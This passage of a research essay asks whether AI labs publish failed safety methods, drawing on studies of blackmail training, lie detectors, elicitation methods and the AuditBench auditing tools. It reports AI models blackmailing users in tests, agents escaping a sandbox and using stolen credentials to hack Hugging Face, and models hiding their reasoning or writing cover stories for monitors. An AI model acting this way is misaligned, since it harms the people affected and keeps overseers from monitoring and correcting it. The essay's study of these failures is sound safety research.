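Kutasov and colleagues also described a method that worked badly. Anthropic first tried to stop Claude from blackmailing people by training it to respond well to tens of thousands of generated scenarios like the ones in the test. In one experiment, researchers finetuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant resisting temptation. The rate of bad behaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

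The researchers got the rate down to about 3% by training on responses in which the assistant explained its ethical reasoning. But they worried that they were training the model to pass the test, because this kind of training did not reduce bad behaviour on a broader assessment. They did better with conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. These looked much less like the test, but the researchers got the same improvement with only 3 million tokens, about 1/28 as much data.

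Anthropic had already trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail when tested, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Its blackmail score alone overstated how well its safety training had worked. Kutasov and colleagues called such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

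### Lie detectors, truth probes and auditing tools

Anthropic's plainest report of a failure is *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026). A reliable lie detector would make it harder for a model to hide bad behaviour. Earlier detectors had done poorly on new kinds of lie, possibly because researchers had trained them on artificial examples. Hopkins and colleagues therefore collected lies that open models told of their own accord. They asked a model a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and looked for contradictions between the answers. For example, a model playing a family's publicist denied a criminal conviction that it had confirmed when asked directly.

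They built 12 settings of this kind and finetuned Google's Gemma 3 models to judge whether they had lied. They trained each detector on half of the types of lie and tested it on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training. On the others, it was only 0.70–0.75, barely better than asking the model without finetuning. At that level, the detector ranked a truthful answer as more suspicious than a lie in 25–30% of pairs. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98–0.99 with simple prompting.

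Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the detectors had learned features of each setting rather than features that lies share. A detector trained on one kind of false claim of inability worked fairly well on another, in which a model pretended to be bad at chess, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role play. The researchers were also unsure of their labels, about a quarter of which changed when they had another model check them. They used only a lightweight form of finetuning and did not test deception in real use.

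Other lie-detection experiments also have uncertain labels. Cooney, Africa and Irving argued in *Did you lie?* that many models trained to lie for these experiments do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes both the earlier successes and the earlier failures of lie detectors hard to interpret.

Labs published such disappointments well before 2025. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, described an obstacle to debate, a method OpenAI researchers had proposed in which two AIs argue and a human judges. A dishonest debater could make an argument so complicated that its opponent could recognise it as wrong but couldn't find the mistake. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers criticised contrast-consistent search, which university researchers had developed to identify what a model represents as true without using any correct answers. The method takes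 a statement and its opposite and looks for a direction in the model's activations that gives the two confident, opposite scores. The DeepMind team showed that this direction could track something other than truth, such as whether a character in the prompt agreed with the statement.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) extended this criticism to a wider range of methods. Developers would like to use such methods on questions that people can't answer. Some use no correct answers in training, and others train on easy questions in the hope that the model will generalise to hard ones. The researchers, who included an Anthropic employee and participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, suspected that earlier tests had been too easy.

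When the researchers added a character's opinion to maths problems, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. In another test, the methods had to sort political statements by whether they were factually correct, but nearly all sorted them by political leaning instead. The researchers also tested whether the methods could detect malicious computer commands after training on data in which at least 99% of the examples were safe, as would probably be the case in practice. All but one of the methods scored an AUROC of 0.75 or less. The exception, a probe trained on simple comparisons of numbers, reached 0.87 with a large model but only 0.67 with a small one.

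The methods were also overconfident. They scored political opinions about as extremely as maths answers, although the opinions had no correct answer. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, the blog version, adds that one prompting method marked every liberal opinion as correct. Combining methods sometimes helped, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues admitted that some of their datasets were unrealistic and that they had not tested every approach. Most worryingly, they pointed out that these methods are meant for questions whose answers nobody knows, so in real use they could fail without anyone noticing.

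Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) reported more mixed results in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models to have hidden habits, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and to avoid confessing to them. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each of several tools and made up to ten guesses about its habit. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations.

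The best tool, which used another model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Several other tools helped little or made things worse:

| What the agent could use besides conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many generated prompts for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering, which adjusts the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

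Honesty steering did harm because the adjusted models often admitted to faults they didn't have, so the agent wasted time on false leads. Petri scored low partly because its standard scenarios mostly involve sabotage, and the models in this test were hiding other things. It still helped the agent find some habits that ordinary conversation often missed. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. In one case they raised the number of successful investigations from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, but the number was 14 or 15 with each of three other tools.

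On the hardest models, nine of the twelve tools made the agent perform worse, and none improved its success rate by more than about two percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced useful evidence when tested alone but did not help the agent, because it ignored them, got distracted or misread the evidence. A lab that tested these tools only in isolation could have honestly reported a misleading positive result.

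### What kinds of failure do labs publish?

The table sorts these cases, along with Google DeepMind's report on sparse autoencoders, by who developed the method, whether a product used it and where the result appeared.

| Method | Published by | Whose method? | Used in a product? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI debate | OpenAI, 2020 | OpenAI's | No | Online forum |
| Contrast-consistent search | Google DeepMind, 2023 | University researchers' | No | Preprint |
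| Sparse autoencoders for detecting harmful requests | Google DeepMind, 2025 | The lab's versions of a widely used method | No | Informal online notes |
| Midtraining on documents about good AIs | OpenAI, 2026 | Outside researchers' | No | Company blog |
| Finding true answers without reliable labels | Anthropic, 2026 | Mostly university researchers' | No | Preprint and company blog |
| Several auditing tools | Anthropic, 2026 | Mixed, including Anthropic's | No, they are for testing models | Preprint and company blog |
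| Training on scenarios like the test | Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic's | Yes | Company blog |
| Finetuned lie detectors | Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic's, built for the study | No | Company blog |

In five of the eight cases, the failed method was at least partly the lab's own. None of the studies set out to test a rival company's safeguard, although Li and colleagues used part of a rival's method as a baseline. They outperformed this baseline, finetuning with written reasoning, which came from the deliberative alignment method OpenAI developed for its reasoning models. They left out the reinforcement learning stage, so their result is little evidence of how well OpenAI's full method works.

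Only one of the eight methods had reached a product, and Anthropic described that method's weaknesses in a post about the better techniques it had since adopted. This fits the suspicion that labs publish failures mainly when doing so does them little harm. A more innocent explanation is that research blogs mostly cover research, and engineers who find that a safeguard works badly may fix it without writing about it.

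Some failures of safety training also attract attention because they demonstrate a problem. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 Anthropic study, is a striking example. According to Anthropic's summary, the company trained models to be secretly malicious, and their deception survived its best efforts at alignment training.

Labs published most of these results informally. Anthropic created its Alignment Science Blog partly for findings it didn't think warranted a full publication, and OpenAI describes the posts on its alignment blog as informal updates. Failures can also be hard to spot on these blogs. For example, Anthropic's one-line summary of AuditBench mentions the new benchmark but not the tools that did badly on it.

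Reports of successes often include smaller failures, so the table could be longer. *Teaching Claude Why* also reports that filtering training examples with an existing scoring model did even worse than the researchers' first attempt, and that rewriting documents as chats taught the constitution less effectively. Tice and colleagues report in an appendix that their documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely.

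The table also cannot show how many other failures the labs left unpublished. Anthropic has four entries for 2026 and OpenAI has one. Anthropic may be more willing to publish its failures, but it may also have run more studies or had more of them fail.

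## Why would a lab publish a failed method, and why would it not?

Publishing a failed method mostly helps researchers elsewhere, who can avoid trying the same thing. The lab benefits less, yet its researchers spend weeks on the write-up and the company risks embarrassment.

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by topic and considered how each topic might help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or make its products more useful. Their predictions, which they called tentative, were about which research companies would do, not which results they would release.

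The 2025 essay *On closed-door AI safety research* states with confidence, based on what its author heard from several sources, that labs keep some safety research internal. It is far more tentative about why, but suggests that ordinary reasons such as lack of time probably explain most of it. It also lists commercial motives for what it calls "safety hoarding", and attributes them to executives, lawyers and communications staff, not to researchers, but this list is largely conjecture.

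Most of the commercial motives in the essay are reasons to hide a success. A lab might want to be the only one with a safe product, save a technique until regulators demand it, or avoid criticism for not using a method that works but is too expensive. These motives don't apply to a method that failed. If labs do act on them, the public record is missing successes as well as failures, and may be less skewed toward successes than it would otherwise be.

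### The researcher and the team

A team usually needs less evidence to abandon a method than to publish its failure. A team that tests a new monitoring tool for two weeks and sees no benefit may be sensible to stop, but a sceptical reader would want evidence that the method itself was at fault. Gathering that evidence might take another six weeks and teach the team little that affected its own plans. Smith and colleagues did this kind of extra work when disappointing first results led them to retrain their sparse autoencoders to make sure the comparison was fair. They would have had less reason to retrain them if the sparse autoencoders had done better in the comparison.

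Labs may also set a high standard for papers to protect their reputations, and may expect teams to apply their findings internally before sharing them outside the lab. Researchers may think that minor engineering work isn't original enough to publish. The essay on closed-door research suggests these as neutral explanations. None of them requires anyone to want the result kept secret, and colleagues at the lab may know all about the failure.

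### Are universities any different?

University researchers have many of the same reasons to stay silent. Emery, O'Donnell and Dhand (2025) surveyed 11,069 researchers in many fields for the publisher Springer Nature. Of these, 1,489 had obtained null results and thought it important to share such results, but had never tried to. *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal*, a chapter of the survey report, gives their concerns:

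| Concern about publishing a null result | Share of the 1,489 |
|---|---|
| Journals are unlikely to accept it | 69% |
| Other researchers are less likely to cite it | 35% |
| There is no incentive to share it | 32% |
| Co-authors or the research group would not want to | 25% |
| It takes too much time | 20% |
| The institution or funder does not permit it | 9% |

Journals may accept null results more often than researchers expect. In one survey, 58% of the 2,119 people who had submitted a paper based mostly on null results said a journal had accepted their most recent one. But researchers probably submit their most convincing null results, and the survey has no comparable figure for positive results.

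Even a useful negative result may earn its author little credit. One materials scientist said in the survey that their paper had shown that a line of research on removing sulphur from coal rested on false positives. Work in the area practically stopped, so few people were left to cite the paper. A physicist reported losing a grant after showing that a famous group's method was unreliable in some cases.

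The problem is also common outside computing. The Federation of American Scientists cites a survey in which 454 animal researchers estimated that half of all animal experiments go unpublished, often because the results were not statistically significant. It also occurs in AI safety research outside the labs. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post recalled finding in 2023, during a research training programme, that linear probes classified well but mostly relied on accidental patterns in the data. The results appeared only as one figure in a paper on a broader subject.

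Universities and companies reward different things. An academic whose project fails still needs papers, so they have a reason to publish something, but they may also be tempted to make the result look positive. A researcher at a lab can build a successful career by improving the company's models, so dropping a failed project does them little harm. Unlike most university departments, companies also have products to protect.

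### What a company could lose

If a lab announced that a safeguard in its current chatbot missed a quarter of dangerous requests, customers might leave and politicians might ask questions. Companies are aware of such risks. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares, Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, which could lead to safety incidents, regulatory intervention or reputational harm. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks in the 335-page filing.

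Anthropic also told investors that its position on AI safety could provoke "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. The filing is good evidence of what the company thinks could harm it, but not evidence that it has suppressed any result. Companies must disclose risks before selling shares, and they can do so in general terms without naming a safeguard that works badly.

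The legal incentives are less straightforward. Delaney and colleagues suggested that a court may be more likely to find a company negligent if the company demonstrably knew how its product might be unsafe. They were discussing models deliberately trained to misbehave, but the argument applies at least as well to a safeguard that the company knows is weak. A company that kept the result private would still know about the weakness, and a court might later see its internal documents. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer that nobody ran the test at all.

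Concealment can also be expensive. The essay on closed-door research describes how General Motors knew that a faulty ignition switch could shut off a car's engine and disable its airbags, but took about ten years to recall the 2.5 million affected vehicles. The company paid compensation for 399 claims, 124 of them for deaths, and forfeited $900 million to the US government.

Publishing a failure may also save a rival from repeating it. Karl and colleagues cite a game-theory model by Bobtcheff and others in which competing researchers are better off publishing negative results, unless the competition is close to winner-takes-all, like a race for a patent. Some people at frontier labs may see their own competition that way, and would then count a rival's three wasted months as an advantage. In a partial precedent, people in the self-driving car industry told interviewers that safety knowledge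 gave their companies a competitive edge, though that study was about sharing crash data rather than failed methods.

This probably matters more for some kinds of safety research than others. One commenter on the essay argued that business customers will pay for a model that avoids everyday failures, but have little reason to pay for a lower risk of human extinction, because everyone else shares that benefit. On this view, companies have much stronger commercial reasons to keep secret their work on safeguards that customers notice than their research on hypothetical future systems.

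### Defensible reasons for withholding

A lab may withhold some results because they could help people misuse AI. A detailed account of why a filter fails to block questions about biological weapons would also explain how to get past it. Delaney and colleagues thought that research on resisting attacks was especially likely to stay unpublished for this reason, and that interpretability research raised relatively few such concerns. But a lab can often report that a method failed without explaining how to exploit the weakness, and can give the details after replacing the safeguard.

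Secrecy is harder to judge when a method could also make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a safety technique and helped make chatbots commercially successful. A list of failed variations could help a less careful developer or a competitor find one that works. A lab can therefore have both a public-spirited and a selfish reason to withhold the list, and outsiders may be unable to tell which one mattered.

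A third worry is self-fulfilling misalignment, in which published accounts of AI misbehaviour enter the training data of future models and may make them misbehave. The evidence for it is weak so far. Tice and colleagues trained a small model on documents about badly behaved AIs, and it became only slightly more likely to choose harmful options. OpenAI found that the harm tended to disappear in a larger model after reasoning training. A few extra research papers would also be a far smaller share of the training data than those documents were.

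Alex Turner, who named the effect, proposed filtering the training data and did not want pessimists about AI to stop sharing their opinions. Turner doubted that self-censorship would make a difference among trillions of other tokens. The worry is mainly a reason to be careful with demonstrations of problems. A report that a linear probe beat a sparse autoencoder does not describe a misbehaving AI that a model could imitate. Reports on how to evade a particular monitor are more troubling, since a future model might learn the monitor's weakness from them.

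The essay's author also accepts a short delay for preliminary findings that could cause a false alarm. All these reasons leave a lot to a company's judgement. Anthropic, for example, says in its *Voluntary Commitments* that it shares "some of these research findings" on emerging risks.

### Why publish anyway?

Individual researchers may gain more from publishing a null result than they expect. *The benefits of sharing null results*, another chapter of the Springer Nature report, found that of 1,228 researchers whose null results a journal had accepted, 20% said publication had improved their reputation and 3% said it had harmed it. People who had a good experience may have been more likely to answer the survey. Still, a forum curator chose to feature Smith and colleagues' post partly because it reported negative results.

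A team that publishes a failed method can get useful criticism, and someone else may solve its problem. OpenAI's *Hello World*, the first post on the company's alignment blog, compares the blog to a lab notebook for work that would otherwise have gone unpublished, and invites early feedback. Publishing also helps with recruitment, because researchers can see what they would work on and whether they could talk about it in public. *Hello World* ends with a job advertisement. Delaney and colleagues thought that interpretability research could attract technical staff, though it would do little to impress customers.

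Publishing a negative result can also influence what other people study. In the Springer Nature survey, 27% of researchers said they had changed planned work to avoid repeating a null result, and 13% said they had cancelled some. Negative results from a frontier lab could have an unusually large effect. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for their work on safety and reliability than any of the major US academic institutions it tracks. If a lab persuades outside researchers to leave a dead end, it may later be able to use what they discover instead. This influence also makes a mistaken negative result more harmful, so there is good reason to publish the details along with the conclusion.

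A company that reports its failures should be more believable when it reports a success. This works best if outsiders know the company would have published either result. Otherwise it could earn the same trust by releasing a few harmless failures and keeping the damaging ones private.

Finally, many people at these companies want the whole field to succeed, including their competitors' safety teams. Delaney and colleagues acknowledged that all three companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI. They left values out of their analysis because they couldn't tell how values would affect the choice of topics, and because companies might become more driven by profit. That omission matters more for the decision to publish a failure, because the commercial benefit is often so small that the result may come out only if someone on the team cares enough to write it up.

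One forecast by Delaney and colleagues suggests that commercial incentives are an imperfect guide to what labs will study. They found only one paper in which researchers built models with dangerous traits to study them, and expected the topic to remain unattractive to companies because it could alarm the public and encourage regulation. They allowed that Anthropic might be an exception. Anthropic has since built dozens of such models for AuditBench, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also taken an interest in the topic. Either values mattered more than Delaney and colleagues expected, or this research was better for a company's reputation.

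### Why alarming findings can be easier to publish

A problem demonstration can make a lab look good even when its model behaves badly. The researchers found something important before it hurt anyone, and readers may conclude that the company is looking harder for problems than its competitors. If other companies' models do the same thing, the finding looks like a fact about AI in general instead of a defect in one product. Evidence that AI is dangerous can also support a company's account of why it exists. Anthropic's founders, for example, told prospective shareholders that they had started the company largely to help the world gain the benefits of AI and avoid its dangers.

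A lab takes a risk when it reports that one of its safeguards failed. The failure reflects on the lab, and customers may reasonably ask whether they are still relying on that safeguard. The lab can show that it tests its work honestly, but it has to admit that it can't yet do something it had hoped to do. Reporting the failure of a research tool, such as a sparse autoencoder, carries little of this risk.

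Publishing a demonstration of a problem can still backfire. After Anthropic reported that Claude would sometimes blackmail people or report users to the authorities in tests, one commenter on the essay complained that the press had punished the company for its openness. Another thought Anthropic seemed to present reporting users as a desirable feature. A third pointed out that the company's own document had described such behaviour as reaching "concerning extremes". Companies therefore can't count on admiration for publishing bad news about a model, though they are more likely to get it for that than for publishing bad news about a safeguard.

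### Testable predictions

If these incentives matter, labs should publish a larger share of their failures with abstract research tools than of those with safeguards in current products. The published failures in the earlier table fit this pattern, but labs may test many more research tools, and they have a legitimate reason to withhold safeguard failures that could help attackers. A better test would be to look at safeguards whose weaknesses wouldn't help an attacker, such as training meant to stop a chatbot from flattering its users. If published failures of these safeguards are just as scarce, the fear of misuse can't be the main explanation.

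Another prediction is that labs publish problems they have fixed more often than problems they haven't. A former OpenAI policy researcher quoted in the essay described roughly this pattern. Anthropic's account of its weak training against blackmail also fits, because the company published it along with a better method. Anthropic published its failed lie detectors without a fix, but they were not part of a product. This prediction is harder to test because researchers try to solve the problems they find, and a paper with a solution is more appealing in any field. Dates would help to test it. If a lab repeatedly knew about a weakness for a year and then published within weeks of fixing it, the lab was probably waiting for the fix.

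As competition between labs increases, reports of failed methods that might also improve a product will probably become scarce sooner than reports of failed interpretability tools. Labs are also likely to report more failures of well-known methods than of new ones, but so are universities, so that pattern would be weak evidence about industry. Comparing product-related methods with interpretability tools would be more informative, and a fair test would use only failures published after the prediction was written down.

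## What evidence is there that labs hold safety findings back?

Current and former employees have described AI companies blocking, delaying or discouraging some of their research. Most of these accounts concern policy work, the economic effects of AI or comparisons between products. None describes a company suppressing evidence that an alignment method had failed.

Unlike the published record, testimony can reveal whether somebody blocked a study or nobody wrote it up. But many of the witnesses are anonymous, and some left their jobs unhappy. Several of their remarks come second-hand from the 2025 essay *On closed-door AI safety research*. Its author asked current and former employees about publication and warned that the results weren't perfectly thorough or balanced.

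### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to the essay's summary, they had to convince several staff members first, and "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, another summary of the report, describes current and former employees who could publish papers only after a delay or not at all.

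Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become particularly cautious about papers that might help competitors, or make Gemini look less capable or less safe than rivals such as GPT-4. The concern about safety is the most directly relevant to failed methods, because a study showing that Gemini gave dangerous advice more readily than its rivals, for example, would suggest that Gemini's safety training had worked less well.

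Besides work that made its own models look weak, Google DeepMind held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to researchers cited in Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Blocking both kinds seems to reflect a general reluctance to criticise products in public, since a company that only wanted to look better than its rival would have published the work on OpenAI's models. It is hard to tell which company benefited.

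DeepMind's safety researchers evidently kept some freedom. Smith and colleagues published disappointing results from their tests of sparse autoencoders in March 2025, shortly before the newspaper's report, and their team announced in December that it had given up on reverse-engineering models. Around then, a member of DeepMind's safety staff wrote in an online discussion that they mostly posted informal work directly to research forums. But neither of the interpretability team's announcements made Gemini look worse than a competitor, so the rules that the former researchers complained about may not have applied to them.

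Delaying publication does less harm than refusing it, but six months is a long time in this field. OpenAI published its disappointing results on midtraining in March 2026, two months before Anthropic researchers reported success with a related method. Under a six-month embargo, OpenAI's report would have come out four months after Anthropic's, and outsiders would have seen only the success in the meantime.

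### How much of OpenAI's safety work is unpublished?

Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work wasn't published and that OpenAI should do more to publish it. Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, has written that OpenAI publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

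These statements can both be true because they are about different kinds of work. French-Owen saw more focus on practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons, than on theoretical ones, such as models that seek power. Suppose OpenAI ran 80 practical projects and published 10, and ran 20 projects on existential risk and published 15. It would then have published 75% of its existential risk projects, even though 75% of its safety projects overall were unpublished.

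If the real numbers are anything like this, most of the unpublished work is about practical risks. Researchers in that area are more likely to be testing safeguards for current products, so a company has more reason to hide failures. But French-Owen did not claim that OpenAI was quicker to publish successes than failures, so the unpublished work may not bias the public record.

Employees have had different experiences of publishing research on existential risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, recalled resistance to a few projects that drew attention to the subject. Gao had not felt pressure to stop, but conceded that an average employee who tried to do the same work might disagree. Both accounts could be accurate, since mild disapproval from a manager might stop one researcher and not another. Adler's complaint was about research that drew attention to a danger, not research that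 reported a failed remedy.

Two anonymous former employees also gave the essay's author mixed accounts. A policy researcher said that getting approval to publish had come to require more and more steps. A technical employee said that the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people, had mostly been free to publish. OpenAI disbanded that team in 2024, so the second account may be out of date. The technical employee added that breakthroughs tend to spread informally. If failures do too, researchers at neighbouring labs may know about results unknown to researchers at distant universities.

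Naomi Bashkansky, who joined OpenAI's alignment team in January 2025, reported finding more safety research there than expected, but said much of it had no suitable place to be published. It was often too short or informal for OpenAI's main blog, and most of the company's researchers did not use LessWrong, a forum where others post such work. Bashkansky gave this explanation in December 2025, when OpenAI launched its alignment blog as an easier outlet.

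According to Bashkansky, the obstacle was the lack of a suitable place to publish, not a manager's refusal. Less than four months later, the new blog published OpenAI's report on the failure of midtraining. The report might have come out anyway, but it is the kind of preliminary result that Bashkansky hoped the blog would make public.

### Departures and the dispute over economic research

Several people who left OpenAI in 2024 criticised its approach to safety, though their complaints were not always about publication. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 employees working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained. He described people "individually giving up" as the company concentrated on products. Jan Leike, who helped lead the Superalignment team, said safety had taken second place to "shiny products".

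These are complaints about priorities. Departures on this scale can still add to the file drawer, because some people who leave will have unfinished studies that nobody else takes over.

Kokotajlo also gave a reason not to read much into former employees' earlier silence. He refused to sign an exit agreement that restricted criticism of OpenAI, and shared the details with a journalist at Vox. OpenAI had used such agreements since at least 2019. It stopped using them in 2024 and released former employees from them, but until then a former researcher who wanted to complain about a blocked paper might have had a strong reason to keep quiet.

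Miles Brundage, who led a team that advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024, wanting more freedom and time to work on industry-wide issues. Fortune (2024) noted that he was not the first person at OpenAI to have problems over research they wanted to publish. Chief executive Sam Altman had earlier berated Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. The paper was already public, so this was not a case of withholding, but an employee who heard about the argument might reasonably have hesitated to write a similar one.

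OpenAI disbanded Brundage's team and moved its economic researchers under a new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. In December 2025, WIRED reported that Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher there, had left in September after growing frustrated with limits on what the team could publish. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, Cunningham described a conflict between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm" in an internal farewell message. At least one other member of the team had also left.

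Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* reports that, according to WIRED's sources, OpenAI had become more "guarded" about research suggesting that AI could damage the economy. If they are right, a study's findings affected its chances of publication. Their account is therefore stronger evidence of selective reporting than French-Owen's remark, which does not distinguish good results from bad ones. But eWeek and Landymore both relied on WIRED, so they don't independently confirm its account.

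The dispute is also only loosely relevant to alignment methods. A company might interfere with a forecast that AI will eliminate many jobs, because the forecast could affect elections and legislation. It might never notice a report that a lie detector fails on new kinds of lie, since that will mostly interest specialists.

### The October 2026 dismissals

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information for a task. OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI, to investigate, and METR released a detailed report in late August.

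On October 1, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation and that Balesni had also worked on it. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. A week later they published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight groups in which they defended their conduct and warned that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

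Each of them described a different situation:

- Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to the way he communicated with METR. It told him this in person and not in writing, and he replied publicly that talking to METR had been his job.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. She later clicked on a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.
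- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

OpenAI disputed this, saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In the statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies". It told Forlini there had been a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the firings to METR or Hugging Face. It also denied abandoning its commitment to safety, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's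 commitment to safety* (2026).

The two sides disagree about whether the rules were clear. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies at the time. OpenAI has not published the details of the alleged violations, so outsiders can't check whether the three broke an established rule or misjudged an unsettled one. Both sides also have an interest in how the dispute looks.

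The three do not allege in the letter that OpenAI suppressed a failed method. Korbak had led the midtraining study, and OpenAI published its disappointing results about seven months before firing him. The three also praise the company's earlier culture, in which staff could disagree openly and consult outside experts. If anything, their letter suggests that safety researchers were fairly free to speak before October 2026. They note that 394 employees had signed a petition on pacing the development of frontier AI.

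Fear could still keep researchers from reporting failures, even if no one orders them to hide anything. A researcher with a puzzling null result might normally ask a friend at METR whether to write it up. If the researcher no longer knows what they are allowed to discuss, they may skip that conversation and move on to another project. So far, the evidence for this comes mainly from the three people OpenAI fired, who can describe what they have heard from colleagues but no longer work there.

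They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a reason to end its work with METR. That has not happened, and in November OpenAI announced agreements for METR and three other organisations to work as embedded assessors, meaning outside evaluators with access inside the company.

The letter touches on chain-of-thought monitoring, a safety method that is getting weaker. Developers can look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before giving an answer. Korbak had investigated why this monitoring had become less reliable in OpenAI's Astra models. On September 1, *The Information* reported concerns over monitoring Astra, and the three researchers denied leaking those concerns.

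OpenAI had disclosed the general problem. The letter quotes public statements by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the ability to monitor chains of thought was "fragile" and getting worse. OpenAI and other labs rely on this kind of monitoring, so his statements are an important exception to the idea that companies admit weaknesses only in research tools. But outside researchers can't learn from a general warning how often monitoring fails or what has gone wrong, so it is less useful to them than a detailed study.

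### Anthropic and the problem of time

The testimony about Anthropic is more favourable, but there is less of it. In late 2023, a prominent member of its technical staff told the essay's author that the company had a policy of publishing safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. The author got the impression that Anthropic weighed the benefits of each release against the risk of misuse and the commercial cost, and gave more weight to the benefits.

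Another lead researcher gave much the same account in 2025, saying that researchers were "generally very free to publish things" but that teams also considered how much work publication would take. Confirming that a method failed takes extra work, so a team could easily decide not to publish the result.

Both researchers were anonymous and were describing their own employer. Senior staff may also find it easier than junior colleagues to get approval to publish. But the two researchers' accounts fit Anthropic's record of publishing several failed methods in 2026. Anthropic had used one of these methods, training against blackmail, in released models.

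*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) is a more worrying report, based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies. The sources said unreleased models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

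If the sources are right, the companies have evidence that existing safety methods work badly on models that outsiders can't test. Mills did not report that either company had blocked a paper about this, and leaders of both have publicly warned about losing control of AI. Anthropic's head of alignment research, for example, wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. Outsiders have therefore heard the warnings, but some of the evidence reached them through anonymous employees.

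OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe and that it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. It noted that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow time for better security. Both companies described how they handle dangerous models, but neither addressed which research it publishes.

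### Has a lab suppressed a failed alignment method?

A convincing case would need a completed test of an identifiable method, a researcher who wanted to release the result, and someone with authority who stopped them. It would also help to know why, since a company might have blocked the release to avoid helping attackers. The table compares the main accounts by these standards.

| Account | Who provided it? | What kind of work? | What happened to it? |
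|---|---|---|---|
| *Financial Times* on DeepMind | Current and former staff, mostly anonymous | Product comparisons and commercially valuable research | Blocked or delayed |
| French-Owen on OpenAI | Named former engineer | Safety work, with more focus on practical risks | Mostly unpublished, for unstated reasons |
| Gao on OpenAI | Named researcher | Existential risk | Mostly published |
| Adler on OpenAI | Named former employee | Research drawing attention to existential risk | Met resistance |
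| Bashkansky on OpenAI | Named researcher | Short or informal safety research | Had no suitable outlet |
| WIRED on OpenAI | Internal message and anonymous sources | Economics | Restricted |
| Korbak and colleagues on OpenAI | Three named former employees | Contact with outside safety groups | No claim that OpenAI withheld a finding |
| Two researchers on Anthropic | Anonymous staff | Safety research | Sometimes not worth the effort to publish |
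| Mills on OpenAI and Anthropic | Anonymous sources | Control of unreleased models | No claim that either company blocked a paper |

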